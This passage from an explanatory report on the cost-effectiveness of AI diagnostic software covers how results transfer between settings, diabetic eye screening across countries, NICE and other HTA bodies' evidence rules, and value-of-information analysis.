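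The only study in Vithlani and colleagues' review that judged AI not cost-effective also came from a trial. It tested AI reading of chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Malawi and found that it cost $4,520 per QALY, too much for that setting. A model of AI for the same disease in Pakistan found that it cost $43 per year of healthy life gained compared with one existing test and saved money compared with another. But the Malawi analysis covered only eight weeks and few events, so it may have missed much of the benefit of early treatment.

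Other trial-based results are favourable. Gao and colleagues' review includes a randomised trial of AI for diagnosing malnutrition in hospital patients and an analysis linked to a trial of AI that detects a weakly pumping heart from an electrocardiogram. Both found AI cost-effective, although the heart study used an assumed price. A study of cancer screening among disadvantaged people also found AI cost-effective, and was the only one of the 32 diagnostic evaluations to rely on trial data without an economic model. Hill and Roadevin also favoured AI for breast screening, using data from a prospective study.

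Evaluations that use trial data are therefore not always unfavourable to AI, but their results are more mixed than those from models alone. There are too few of them to estimate how much models overstate the benefit, and the label "trial-based" can be misleading. *A machine learning model for predicting ischemic and bleeding risk* (2026) uses this label for an analysis of which heart patients should take blood-thinning drugs for longer. The costs and health outcomes came from hypothetical scenarios in which doctors followed the AI's advice, so the analysis provides no evidence of whether they would.

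## Can a result from one setting be used in another?

Few health systems can afford to evaluate every AI product themselves, so many rely on studies from elsewhere. A result is **generalisable** if it holds in a new setting without adjustment, and **transferable** if it holds after adjustment for differences such as local prices. García-Mochón, Rovira Forns and Espin (2021), in *Cost transferability problems in economic evaluation*, use these definitions, which match those of an ISPOR task force. They expect few results to be generalisable, because the two settings would have to be alike in everything that affects costs or health.

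Researchers use "transferable" and "generalisable" differently. Kim, Bacon and Neumann (2019), in *Assessing the Transferability of Economic Evaluations*, call a study highly transferable if others can use its results without adjustment, which ISPOR calls generalisable. Readers should therefore check whether a result labelled "transferable" needs adjusting before they use it.

Settings can also differ within a country. García-Mochón and colleagues give the example of a treatment that shortens hospital stays. It may be good value in a specialist hospital, where each day is expensive, but poor value in a local hospital, where a day costs much less.

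### One test in two clinics

In the running example, 5% of the people scanned have the disease. Suppose a second clinic uses the same software and readers, with the same accuracy and prices, but only 0.5% of its patients have the disease.

| Per 10,000 scans | 5% have the disease | 0.5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Extra ill people found | 40 | 4 |
| Extra false alarms | 190 | 199 |
| Extra cost | £187,000 | £117,700 |
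| Extra QALYs | 19.81 | 1.801 |
| ICER | £9,440 | £65,350 |
| Net monetary benefit at £25,000 per QALY | £308,250 | −£72,675 |

The second clinic spends less on treatment than the first, but it pays as much for the software and slightly more for false alarms, and it gains less than a tenth as many QALYs. At a threshold of £25,000 per QALY, the service is worth buying only at the first clinic. With these inputs, at least 1.4% of patients must have the disease for the service to be worth its cost.

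The second clinic would lose £22,675 even if the software were free, because the software causes about 50 false alarms there for each extra case it finds. Finding a case is worth only as much as avoiding about 32 false alarms.

A different cut-off might help, since the best one depends on prevalence. If a stricter cut-off gave readers a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 92%, the second clinic's net monetary benefit would rise to £35,675, because readers would raise fewer false alarms than they do without AI. The first clinic would get £221,750, less than with the original cut-off. A published evaluation that tests only one cut-off may therefore lead a clinic to reject software that could be worth using at another.

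In practice, accuracy would probably change too. A clinic where so few people are ill is likely to be screening people without symptoms, and those who do have the disease are often at an earlier stage, when it is harder to see.

### Checklists for transferring a result

The best-known method is the decision chart in *A decision chart for assessing and improving the transferability of economic evaluation* (Welte, Feenstra and colleagues, 2004). The analyst first applies knock-out criteria, rejecting a study if its technology is not comparable to the one under consideration, its comparator is not relevant locally, or its quality is too low.

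The analyst then compares the two settings on 14 factors.

| Group | Factors |
|---|---|
| Methods | Perspective, discount rate, how the study valued medical care, how it valued lost work |
| Health system | Prices, differences in clinical practice, available technology |
| Population | How common the disease is, case mix, life expectancy, preferences about health, acceptance of care, time lost from work, spread of disease |

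Depending on how the settings differ, correcting for inflation and converting the currency may be enough. Otherwise, the analyst has to put local figures into the model and sometimes change its structure. Welte and colleagues suggest varying one input at a time to find the most important adjustments. If some local figures are unavailable, varying several inputs together shows how uncertain the transferred result is. If the result can't be transferred, the model or study design may still save time in a new evaluation.

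In *The Transferability of Economic Evaluations*, Knies, Ament and Evers tested the chart by using 14 foreign studies to predict the results of a Dutch one. Eight failed the knock-out criteria. The other six predicted Dutch costs better than the full set of 14 did, but predicted effectiveness less well, according to an abstract on the same test, *The Transferability of Economic Evaluations. Validating the Model of Welte*. One test is not enough to show whether the chart works, and the mixed result is not very encouraging.

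The ISPOR task force report *Transferability of Economic Evaluations Across Jurisdictions* (Drummond, Barbieri and Cook, 2009) recommends two approaches, one based on data from individual patients and the other on decision models. With patient-level data from a trial in several countries, for example, analysts can estimate how costs and effects differ between those countries. Few such trials exist for AI diagnostics, so analysts usually have to adapt a model.

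The report also contains its own four-question chart. Ahmadnezhad, Kheirandish and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Review of Tools and Approaches for Evaluating the Transferability*, note that this chart builds on the one by Welte and colleagues and shares its limitations, including a reliance on subjective judgement. They reviewed 13 tools and concluded that a more comprehensive one is still needed.

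Official guidance is also scarce. Weise, Büchter and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing transferability in systematic reviews of health economic evaluations*, searched the websites of 158 HTA organisations. Only eight had published specific advice in English or German on judging transferability when reviewing economic evaluations.

These tools have a particular weakness when applied to AI diagnostics. The 14 factors do not include test accuracy, so an analyst could go through the whole list without asking whether the software works on the local scanner. Ahmadnezhad and colleagues found a similar gap in the European network of HTA bodies' toolkit, as it does not specifically address diagnostic tests or screening.

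Combining the factors into a score makes the problem worse, because a study can pass despite a relevant difference between settings. *Economic Evaluations and Equity in the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the Brazilian review of AI in diagnostic imaging, gave each evaluation up to 12 points and considered those with at least 10 transferable. Two of the eight evaluations passed, and one of those was partly set in Brazil. The discount rate was worth two points, although it is one of the easiest things to change in a model. Prevalence was worth only one, so a study could differ from Brazil in prevalence and still pass.

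The scores show that a sound study can be hard to transfer. The trial-based evaluation of tuberculosis screening in Malawi got full marks for quality but only seven of 12 points for transferability. Goeree, He and colleagues (2011), in *Transferability of health technology assessments and economic evaluations*, doubted that an overall score would be practical or useful, because nobody knows how much weight each factor should have.

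### Where to find local figures

Some inputs are easy to replace with local data, but others require a new accuracy study.

| What differs | Source of a local figure | Is a new accuracy study needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Past test results or disease registers | No |
| Case mix | Patient records | Yes, if patients or the stage of their disease differ much from the original study |
| Scanner and population | A test of the software on local patients | Yes |
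| Best operating point | Local prevalence and costs, with accuracy at several cut-offs | Yes, unless existing accuracy data fit local patients |
| Wages and prices | Pay scales and invoices | No |
| Volume | Number of scans a year | No |
| Access to treatment | Referral and treatment records | No |
| Comparator | An audit of the present service | Yes, if nobody knows how accurate it is |
| Threshold | The health system's own rule | No |

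**Costs** need more than a currency conversion. Converting a total at the exchange rate assumes that all prices differ between settings by the same proportion, but a hospital may pay local wages and an international price for software. In the running example, the reading time that AI frees is worth about £10,000 at £60 an hour but only £2,000 at £12 an hour, while the software may still cost £50,000.

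García-Mochón and colleagues recommend separating the quantity of each resource from its price, because both can differ between countries. Usual care might involve one visit to a health centre in one country and three in another, for example. Many papers don't report quantities and prices in a way that allows this. *General Transferability of Model-Based Economic Evaluations* examined 11 models and found that separate reporting of quantities and prices was among their weakest points.

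The **comparator** is often harder to transfer than the new technology. Hospitals in two countries may use the same software in the same way, but it may replace a specialist in one country and a nurse in the other.

The cost-effectiveness threshold differs between health systems. QALYs may also differ, because people in different countries value the same state of health differently. Kim and colleagues cite research in which switching from British to American values doubled cost-effectiveness ratios.

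### Local validation as an economic input

*What Do International Pharmacoeconomic Guidelines Say about Economic Data Transferability?* reviewed 27 sets of national guidelines and found agreement that treatment effects transfer well between settings, while unit costs and patients' underlying risk do not. The accuracy of AI depends on the images it analyses, which vary with the camera, the staff who take them and the patients, so it should not be assumed to transfer as well as a treatment effect.

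The reported accuracy of EyeArt, which reads photographs of the retina, varies widely. According to the review of diabetic eye screening by Leigh and colleagues, its specificity was 20% in a London evaluation, 65.7% in an evaluation in US clinics and 100% in the Oslo pilot. Part of this range comes from differences in what counted as disease, and the Oslo pilot was very small. Even so, an analyst would have little reason to trust any one of these figures for a new country.

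Accuracy can also differ between groups of patients. The Brazilian review describes a study of 129,819 X-ray images in which AI missed disease more often in some gender, ethnic and socioeconomic groups. A country with a different mix of these groups would get a different average accuracy.

An analyst can estimate the value of testing the software locally before buying it. Suppose the hospital in the running example thinks there is a one in four chance that AI will not improve sensitivity on its scanners but will still cause extra false alarms. The hospital would lose £111,750 a year in that case and gain £308,250 a year otherwise, so buying without a test has an expected value of £203,250 a year. A perfectly reliable test would let the hospital avoid the one in four chance of a loss. That is worth about £27,900 for each year it would have used the software, or nearly £140,000 over five years.

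If waiting for the study's results delayed a useful service by six months, the expected loss would be about £101,600, most of the test's value. Running the software on stored local scans is faster, but measures only the software's accuracy, not how readers respond to it. A sensible compromise is to test the software on stored scans first, then measure readers' accuracy during a short initial contract.

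The size of the study depends on prevalence. Measuring a sensitivity of 88% to within about six percentage points takes around 120 people with the disease. The hospital in the running example would find that many among 2,400 patients, but the clinic with a prevalence of 0.5% would need 24,000. The clinic would have to add known cases from its archive or pool its data with other clinics.

### AI screening for diabetic eye disease

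Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Many countries therefore regularly photograph the eyes of people with diabetes, and trained graders or doctors check the pictures. AI can do all of the grading, or it can filter the photographs so that a person checks only those it flags.

Xie, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for teleophthalmology-based diabetic retinopathy screening in a national programme*, compared both options with human grading in Singapore. They took the actual cost of screening 39,006 patients in 2015 and used a decision tree to estimate what AI would have cost.

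| Grading method | Cost per patient per year |
|---|---|
| Human graders | $77 |
| AI alone | $66 |
| AI, with a person checking positive results | $62 |

AI alone costs more than AI with a human check because it raises more false alarms. Leigh and colleagues list its specificity as 81.8%, compared with 99.6% when a person checks the positive results. Among 1,000 people without serious disease, AI alone would wrongly refer 182, while the combined method would wrongly refer four. Paying someone to check the flagged photographs costs less than sending all those people to a specialist.

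Xie and colleagues estimated that the combined method would save Singapore $489,000 a year, about 20% of its screening costs. They projected that the saving would reach $15 million a year by 2050, when a million people there may have diabetes. This projection implies that the saving per patient will stay at $15 for three decades.

Two features of the study limit how far its result transfers. It is a cost-minimisation analysis, so it leaves out treatment and blindness. The review *Artificial intelligence for telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening* also reports that the software was trained on 76,370 Singaporean images, so the software should suit local patients unusually well. According to the same review, the result depended most on grader costs, specificity and IT costs, all of which may differ elsewhere.

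#### Why the ranking changes

The table compares AI with human grading in other settings. Most figures come from Leigh and colleagues' review, and the rural Chinese costs come from *Cost-effectiveness of artificial intelligence screening for diabetic retinopathy in rural China* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2022). The studies counted different things as screening costs, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

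| Setting | Cost with AI and with humans | Sensitivity of AI and of humans | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | $9.60 and $10.10 per screen | 80.5% and 100% | Humans |
| Rural China | $1.45 and $3.21 per patient | 90.8% and 96% | AI |
| Thailand | $1.00 and $1.70 per person | 95% and 73.7% | AI |
| England | $147 and $153 per year | 75.9% and 72.6% | AI |
| Scotland | $147 and $140 per year | 75.9% and 59.5% | Humans |

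Leigh and colleagues attribute much of the difference between countries to wages. AI saves more money in Singapore, Australia and the UK, where graders are expensive, than in China. In Shanghai it saved only 50 cents per screening, so there was little saving to offset any loss of health.

But in Thailand AI saved just 70 cents, so wages do not explain why it did well there. It also improved health, because the Thai graders missed about a quarter of the disease. The Shanghai researchers assumed that their retinal experts never made a mistake, which accounts for part of the difference between the two results. Leigh and colleagues consider this assumption the study's main limitation.

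The English and Scottish results come from one study, which compared an older automated system for detecting swelling at the centre of the retina with each country's graders. English graders missed more disease than the software and also raised more false alarms, with a specificity of 66.8% against the software's 73.7%. Scottish graders also missed more disease than the software, but their specificity was higher, at 79%, and their service cost less. A Scottish programme that relied on the English comparison would have replaced a service that the study found to be better value.

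The value of a small loss of health also differs between countries. *Is Artificial Intelligence the Cost-Saving Lens to Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, a review, describes a five-year model of US clinics for low-income patients. AI screening cost $1,597 per patient and yielded 4.942 QALYs, compared with $2,083 and 4.944 QALYs for the usual eye examinations. AI saved about $259,000 for each QALY lost. The review mistakenly interprets this saving as the investment needed to gain a QALY with AI.

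AI was also cheaper and slightly less effective in Shanghai, but there it saved only about $14,000 to $21,000 for each QALY lost. The American trade-off is acceptable to a US payer with a threshold of $150,000 per QALY. The Shanghai trade-off is acceptable at a threshold equal to China's GDP per person (about $10,300), but not at three times that amount (about $30,800), which Wang and colleagues used in their study of cut-offs.

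Huang and colleagues estimated that using AI in rural China would save $34.86 per person and add 0.04 QALYs, about two weeks of full health. The saving makes sense because AI grading costs less than half as much as grading by ophthalmologists. The health gain is surprising, since the AI in the model has a lower sensitivity than the ophthalmologists and all patients attend follow-up with either method. The AI's specificity is higher, but fewer false alarms would normally reduce costs, not prevent vision loss. Anyone applying these results in another country should be more cautious about the QALY gain than the saving.

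The most cost-effective cut-off can also differ within a country. Leigh and colleagues report that, in the study by Wang and colleagues, this cut-off had a specificity of 77.5% for urban patients and 85.6% for rural ones. Rural patients travel further and lose more income when a false alarm sends them to hospital, so a programme for them should accept slightly more missed disease to reduce false alarms.

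#### Local studies with borrowed data

A study from one's own country may also use foreign data. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of artificial intelligence-based diabetic retinopathy screening in rural China* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) used Taiwanese figures for how fast the disease progresses. An Australian model combined progression data from Hong Kong, the United States, Britain and Australia.

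Accuracy figures sometimes seem to be borrowed too. Leigh and colleagues' table lists the same sensitivity (90.8%) and specificity (98.5%) for two different products, EyeWisdom in the model by Li and colleagues and Airdoc in the model by Huang and colleagues. In the Shanghai study, which used real-world data, EyeWisdom's sensitivity was 80.5%. The product versions or definitions of disease may differ, but a gap of ten percentage points is large enough to change an economic result.

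#### Follow-up, unreadable images and laboratory accuracy

Screening prevents blindness only if people with serious disease then see a specialist. Leigh and colleagues found that only two of their 18 studies modelled different attendance after AI grading than after human grading. Seven assumed the same attendance after both, and two of those assumed that everyone attended. Actual attendance can be far lower. The Australian model used 67.1% for non-Indigenous patients and 20.9% for Indigenous patients.

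Leigh and colleagues argue that assuming equal attendance after AI and human grading may undervalue AI. They cite three studies, two of them randomised trials, in which more patients attended after AI screening, apparently because they got the result and advice on the spot. In the Shanghai model, 50.4% of referred patients see a specialist. AI finds 80.5% of serious disease, so about 41% of people with serious disease reach a specialist after one round of screening, compared with 50.4% under perfect human grading. The two would be equal if attendance after AI screening rose to about 63%.

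This benefit comes from the speed of the result, so evaluators should not assume it for a programme that uploads photographs and sends out AI results a week later. Singapore's cheapest option saves a few dollars on false alarms, but it could lose some of the benefit of immediate advice if patients have to wait for a person to check a positive result. Local data on attendance are therefore as important as local wages.

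**Ungradable images**, which are too poor for the software to read, also received too little attention in most of the studies. Suppose a programme screens 1,000 people without eye disease, using software with a specificity of 90%. If every image is readable, the programme wrongly refers 100 people. If 10% are unreadable and the programme refers those people too, the total rises to 190. The share of unreadable images depends on local cameras, staff training and patients' eyes, so a figure from another clinic may be badly wrong.

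Many of the models took their accuracy figures from tests on stored images instead of routine screening. Leigh and colleagues warn that doing this and ignoring ungradable images may make AI look better than it is, while assuming equal attendance with and without AI may make it look worse. Analysts cannot assume that these errors cancel out, because their sizes vary from place to place.

### How to adapt a published model

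The following procedure combines steps from Welte and colleagues and from Kim and colleagues with a separate check on accuracy.

1. Describe the local decision: who would have the test, what care they get now, what the AI would do and which threshold applies.
2. Reject the study if its AI product, comparator or quality is unsuitable. The structure of its model may still be useful.
3. Run the model with its original inputs and check that it gives the published result. A mismatch may reveal a misprint or a missing assumption.
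4. Change the perspective, time horizon, discount rate, currency and price year to match local rules.
5. Replace the prevalence, quantities of care, prices, volume and rates of follow-up and treatment with local figures.
6. Measure accuracy on local patients and choose the operating point from the results. If this is impossible, calculate the minimum accuracy at which the test is worth its cost.
7. Vary the remaining borrowed inputs, first one at a time and then together, and state which inputs are local and which are not.

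Suppose a hospital adapts the running example and finds that 2% of its patients have the disease and that 75% of the extra cases would get treatment. It then tests the software and measures a sensitivity of 86% with AI. All other inputs stay the same.

| Inputs replaced with local figures | ICER | Net monetary benefit per 10,000 scans |
|---|---|---|
| None | £9,440 | £308,250 |
| Prevalence | £18,040 | £54,300 |
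| Prevalence and treatment rate | £22,880 | £12,300 |
| Prevalence, treatment rate and sensitivity | £29,460 | −£19,200 |

A hospital that used only its own records would have bought the software, but the local accuracy test reverses that decision. Sensitivity fell by just two percentage points, to 86%, which is below the minimum of 87.2% for this hospital. The minimum is higher than the 82.1% in the original example because there are fewer cases to offset the cost of the software and false alarms. Since the measured sensitivity is so close to the minimum, even a large accuracy study might leave the decision uncertain.

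Kim and colleagues give four options for a foreign study: use it as it stands, adjust it, use it with caution or reject it. Using it with caution seems right here. The hospital could reasonably ask for a lower price, since a discount of about £1.90 a scan would be enough to break even.

### Should economic models be open?

An open model is one that anyone can download, run and change. Without one, an analyst has to rebuild the model from a written description or look for a suitable result in the paper. Kim and colleagues suggest using the paper's results when a price differs. If the original study tested a range of prices, the reader can look up the ICER at the local price. This rarely works when several inputs differ, as in the last table, because studies usually vary one input at a time.

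Open models also make errors easier to find, and they show quantities and prices separately even if the paper does not. In *Guidance Document*, Mullins, Onwudiwe and colleagues hope that their advice on local adaptation will encourage researchers to build flexible models from the start. Such models would particularly help countries with few health economists.

Developers have some good reasons to hesitate to share their models. A company that paid for a model may not want competitors to use it, even if invented figures replace the confidential prices and patient data. Someone also has to maintain the model and answer questions about it.

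Users could adjust an open model until it gives the answer they want, but the owner of a closed model can do the same without anyone else being able to check. A more serious risk is that many countries will reuse one flawed model. If ten countries adapted the Swedish mammography model, each could repeat its doubtful assumption about cancers that appear between screening rounds. Their agreement would look like independent confirmation even though it came from a shared mistake.

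The benefits of openness seem clearly greater than the risks for publicly funded evaluations, as long as researchers also build some models independently. If a company refuses to publish its model, a health system can still ask for an unlocked copy under a confidentiality agreement before considering the product.

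## How do public bodies decide when the evidence is thin?

A public body often has to decide about an AI test before anyone knows how the test affects patients' health. Patients may miss years of benefit if it refuses, but if it agrees, hospitals may pay for software that does not help patients and then find it hard to stop using it. As a third option, NICE can let hospitals use a product while the manufacturer collects the missing evidence.

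### What four HTA bodies require

NICE assesses AI diagnostics mainly through its HealthTech programme. In its 2026 manual for the programme, NICE prefers a cost-utility analysis or, if the test is at least as good for health as current care, a comparison of costs. If no study has measured final health outcomes, analysts should use linked evidence and justify each link. A plausible biological connection to health can be enough to include a surrogate outcome in a model, although better evidence gives the committee more confidence in the result.

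Australia's MSAC also accepts linked evidence (an earlier section described its chain of evidence). Canada's Drug Agency advises the country's public health systems, and its 2017 guidelines make cost-utility analysis the standard. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) mainly assesses whether a test benefits patients and prefers trials that compare whole strategies of testing and treatment.

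| Body | Economic analysis | Main outcomes | Linked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE | Cost-utility analysis or cost comparison | QALYs and costs, plus effects on services | Accepted if analysts justify each link |
| MSAC | Cost-utility analysis if the test improves health, cost-minimisation if it is no worse | QALYs where possible | Accepted, with detailed guidance |
| Canada's Drug Agency | Cost-utility analysis | QALYs | Models can combine sources, but there is little advice specific to tests |
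| IQWiG | Not usually part of the assessment | Survival, illness and quality of life | Possible if there are no suitable trials |

A company with a good reader study and a sound model can base a submission on them in England or Australia, but may need a trial in Germany.

NICE also makes some allowance for products that change quickly. Analysts can calculate a **switching value**, the level of performance at which the decision would change, and the committee can publish the performance that new versions must maintain. In the running example, the minimum sensitivity with AI would be 82.8% at a threshold of £20,000 per QALY and 81.7% at £30,000.

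### Two thresholds in England

In HealthTech guidance, NICE generally considers a product cost-effective if its ICER is below £20,000 per QALY. The committee needs a stronger case as the ICER rises above that, particularly beyond £30,000. It considers how certain the estimate is, whether the model misses any benefits, and the effect on health inequalities. The same range applies to a test that saves money but loses some health, as AI grading did in Shanghai.

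NICE's cost-effectiveness range for technology appraisals, which mostly cover medicines, rose to £25,000–£35,000 on 1 April 2026, after the increase was confirmed on 1 December 2025, according to the conference abstract *NICE committee decisions and reasoning around acceptable ICERs*. NICE has proposed using the new range in all its guidance, but in mid-2026 it was still waiting for the government to decide.

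The £25,000 used in the running example is therefore the lower limit for technology appraisals. At £20,000, the service's net monetary benefit would fall from £308,250 to £209,200, and the service would still be worth buying. The difference matters more for borderline products. In the previous section, the ICER rose to £22,880 when the hospital used its own prevalence and treatment rate, which is below the £25,000 lower limit for a medicine but above the £20,000 lower limit for most AI tests.

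Two AI products for the same disease can face different cost-effectiveness limits. NICE's HealthTech programme is assessing software that reads prostate MRI scans, while a NICE technology appraisal is assessing software that helps pathologists examine prostate biopsies. Under the present rules, an ICER of £24,000 would be below the lower limit for the biopsy software but above the one for the MRI software. In NICE's *Consultation comments on the draft remit and draft scope* (2026), one respondent suggested that an early value assessment might suit tools that only assist pathologists.

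The reasons for the rise do little to justify this difference. The government wanted to improve access to treatments, and NICE also mentions support for the life sciences sector. Neither aim implies that the NHS now loses less health when it funds a new product instead of care for other patients.

### Provisional use

NICE's evidence standards framework sets out the evidence that companies should have for digital health products, with stricter standards for products that could do more harm. Since 2022 it has also covered AI that keeps learning. Even when a product meets the standards, only a committee can recommend it.

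For promising products with little evidence, the committee can use a faster process that NICE used to call early value assessment. Under NICE's *Early-use HealthTech guidance assessments*, it considers whether the product could plausibly meet an important need and offer value for money, and whether the NHS can manage the risks of using it early. There are three possible outcomes:

- **Use while further evidence is generated:** the NHS pays for the product from its core budget, and the company arranges funding for the research.
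- **More research is needed:** hospitals can get the product only through company, research or other non-core funding.
- **Should not be used:** the product will not meet the need or offer value for money.

A product in the first group comes with a plan that lists the essential gaps in the evidence, which research should normally be able to fill within three years. NICE contacts the company after six months, can ask for a progress summary after a year, and then expects annual reports. It can withdraw the recommendation if the company stops collecting evidence or the research will not answer the essential questions.

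Under this arrangement, companies have to organise research that could end their NHS sales. The threat of withdrawal gives them a reason to start a study, but less reason to choose a design that could clearly show their product doesn't work.

### Chest X-rays: research only

In September 2023, NICE published its first decision on AI for chest X-rays, *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer*. It covered 14 products for patients referred by their general practitioner. The committee wanted to know whether clinicians using the software found more cancer or reported X-rays faster than clinicians without it.

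It found no evidence for ten of the products. Six studies compared specialists with and without AI, but it was unclear who had referred the patients. Hospital patients are more likely to have lung cancer, often at a later stage that is easier to see, so the committee thought the accuracy figures were unlikely to apply to general practice. Neither of the two studies of reading time found that AI made reading faster. No study reported how often the software failed, or how it affected the time to a CT scan or diagnosis.

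The assessors could not estimate cost per QALY from this evidence. They designed the structure of a future model and calculated a simple budget impact, which covered set-up costs and a subscription for 16,945 images a year. They left out any change in the use of other services because they had no data on it. The committee said it would accept linked evidence in a full model, but there was still too little evidence to link.

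NICE therefore limited the software to research. Hospitals already using it could continue under an evaluation framework, as long as a clinician reviewed every X-ray. The committee was concerned that the software could raise costs without helping patients and that its false positives could overload CT services.

By then, the government had announced its fund for AI diagnostics, and NICE expected evaluations in the participating hospitals to help fill the gaps in the evidence. The committee also hoped for useful evidence from the LungIMPACT trial, which later found that prioritising X-rays with AI did not significantly speed up cancer diagnosis.

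In June 2026, the government nevertheless decided to put the software in every NHS trust. The Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026) calls the technology "proven". It reports that radiologists with AI analyse scans in an average of four days, whereas the most complex cases previously took eight. These figures are not comparable, because the first is an average for all scans and the second covers only the most complex ones.

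NICE has since given its 2023 guidance a new number but left the recommendations unchanged. The national programme may still comply with them, because they allow funding from outside the core NHS budget. But NICE also advised against using the software for clinical decisions until there was more evidence, which is hard to reconcile with a national rollout.

### Fractures: provisional use

NICE was more favourable to software that helps emergency staff find broken bones. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025), its committee allowed four products to be used for two years while their makers collect evidence. It limited a fifth, qMSK, to research because no study had compared clinicians working with and without it.

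The main studies found that readers detected more fractures with AI, and none found a fall in specificity.

| Software | Readers | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoneView | Emergency physicians | 61% | 74% |
| RBfracture | Emergency staff | 74% | 83% |
| Rayvolve | Emergency staff | 79% | 94% |
| TechCare Alert | Radiologists | 92% | 95% |

This evidence also had serious weaknesses. None of the studies took place in British urgent care, and most looked back at stored X-rays. Clinical experts thought that unaided staff would do better in practice than in the studies, which would leave less room for AI to improve their accuracy.

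The assessors built an exploratory model with separate decision trees for the wrist and hand, the ankle and foot, and the hip. Some companies gave no price, so the assessors assumed £1 a scan. They reported the **net health benefit**, which is the QALYs gained minus the QALYs that the same money could produce elsewhere. In the running example, at £20,000 per QALY, the net health benefit is 19.81 − (£187,000 ÷ £20,000) = 10.46 QALYs.

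Three products had a positive net health benefit at that threshold, though most of the 95% intervals included zero. Rayvolve's was negative because its specificity in the model was 67% to 75%, compared with 87% for unaided staff. Its manufacturer objected that these figures came from an outdated version. The committee considered a second study with better results and decided that Rayvolve could plausibly be cost-effective as well.

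The model also understated the harm of a missed fracture by including only pain and a second visit, although a delay can mean more complicated surgery. It overstated the harm of a false positive for the hip by including an unnecessary operation, although doctors would normally order another scan first. Changing the price per scan by less than £3 or adding a set-up cost of £50,000 made little difference. Only changes to accuracy had a large effect.

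The committee's decision to treat the fracture and chest software differently seems reasonable. A radiologist or reporting radiographer later checks the emergency department's reading of a possible fracture, so mistakes can still be corrected. In the chest assessment, the clinician using the software writes the final report. The fracture studies also provided at least some direct evidence on people using the products. The two-year period ends in January 2027, and NICE has not changed the recommendations so far.

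### More recent decisions

NICE's draft guidance would also let hospitals provisionally use five AI products for colonoscopy while researchers collect evidence for four years, according to Digital Health's *NICE recommends AI tools that spot bowel cancer warnings earlier*. That is longer than the usual three-year limit, but too short to establish whether removing more polyps prevents cancer. Researchers could measure the number and cost of follow-up examinations in that time.

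In October 2026, NICE published draft guidance that would allow the use of five AI products for prostate MRI (Patient Safety Learning, *AI tools could spot prostate cancer more accurately, says NICE*, 2026). In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to NICE draft guidance and evidence generation plan*, the urologist Prabhakar Rajan supported further research into whether the software reduces unnecessary biopsies and the detection of harmless tumours. Those outcomes affect the software's value more than the number of suspicious areas it marks does.

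NICE recommended CaRi-Heart in December 2026, according to ICT&health's *NHS to deploy AI for earlier detection of heart attack risk* (2026). The software identifies people at increased risk of a heart attack up to ten years in advance. Until patients have been followed for that long, estimates of its value have to rely on linked evidence about preventive treatment.

### How likely is the decision to be wrong?

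A **probabilistic sensitivity analysis** runs a model thousands of times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random each time. The analyst chooses how likely each value is, using confidence intervals where possible. Related inputs, such as sensitivity and specificity, have to vary together, or the model will combine values that no real test could have.

The option with the highest average net monetary benefit is the best one on present evidence. The probability that it is cost-effective is the share of simulation runs in which it has the highest net monetary benefit. A high probability does not guarantee a large benefit, because an option can be slightly better in most runs and much worse in the rest.

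Suppose the AI in the running example has a 70% chance of working as expected, which gives a net monetary benefit of £308,250 a year, and a 30% chance of not improving sensitivity in practice, which means a loss of £111,750.

expected value of adoption = 0.7 × £308,250 − 0.3 × £111,750 = £182,250

A committee that required a 95% probability of cost-effectiveness would reject this service, even though it is worth £182,250 a year on average. If the hospital could stop at no cost, adopting the service would be worthwhile on average as long as its chance of success was above about 27%.

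The 30% chance of failure has to come from judgement, since a reader study can't measure how readers will behave in a different hospital. NICE prefers analysts to use formal methods to collect such estimates from experts.

### What is more evidence worth?

Value of information analysis estimates how much a health system would gain by reducing this uncertainty, according to a summary from the University of York. It starts with an imaginary study that removes all doubt. The **expected value of perfect information** (EVPI) is the average result if the decision-maker always knew the best option, minus the average result of the best decision on present evidence:

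EVPI = E[max NB] − max E[NB]

Here, NB is the net monetary benefit of an option and E is the average over all the possibilities. With perfect information, the hospital would adopt the AI only if it worked, for an average benefit of 0.7 × £308,250 = £215,775 a year. Subtracting £182,250 leaves £33,525 a year, which equals the 30% chance of failure multiplied by the £111,750 loss the hospital would avoid.

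Information is worth most when the decision is close. If the chance of success were 27%, adopting and refusing would have about the same expected value, and perfect information would be worth about £82,000 a year. If success were nearly certain, perfect information would be worth very little because it would rarely change the decision.

Real studies can be wrong, which sharply reduces their value. If a study had a 90% chance of correctly identifying whether the AI works, following its result would bring the hospital an expected gain of about £8,600 a year, roughly a quarter of the EVPI. If that chance were only 85%, the study would be worth nothing for this decision, because the AI would have a positive expected value even after a negative result and the hospital would buy it either way.

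Research is easier to justify when many hospitals can use the answer. For one hospital over five years, the 90% reliable study is worth about £43,000. For 50 similar hospitals, it is worth about £2.1 million, as long as the AI works either in all of them or in none. A national body may therefore have reason to fund a study that no single hospital would pay for. Analysts can also calculate the value of learning about each input separately to decide what the study should measure.

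Kunst, Siu and Drummond extend CHEERS to value-of-information analyses in *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards Value of Information (CHEERS VOI)*. Their checklist keeps all the CHEERS items, asks for more detail on seven of them and adds six new ones on matters such as the method of analysis. They developed it through three survey rounds, with 30 replies in the first and 24 in the last, followed by a two-day consensus meeting. Clear reporting is particularly important here because the results depend heavily on scale. In the running example, the EVPI is £33,525 for one hospital in one year but about £8.4 million for 50 hospitals over five years.

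### Should a hospital adopt now or wait?

If the hospital in the running example waited two years for more evidence, its patients would lose about 28 QALYs on average. But if it adopted the AI immediately, it might spend money it couldn't recover or make the research harder to finish.

The table compares three policies over five years, assuming that a two-year study gives a definite answer and that someone else pays for it. The second column uses the 70% chance of success, and the third uses a 35% chance, for a more doubtful product.

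| Policy | Expected value with a 70% chance | Expected value with a 35% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now and never check | £911,000 | £176,000 |
| Adopt now, and stop after two years if the study is negative | £1,012,000 | £394,000 |
| Wait for the study, and adopt only if it is positive | £647,000 | £324,000 |

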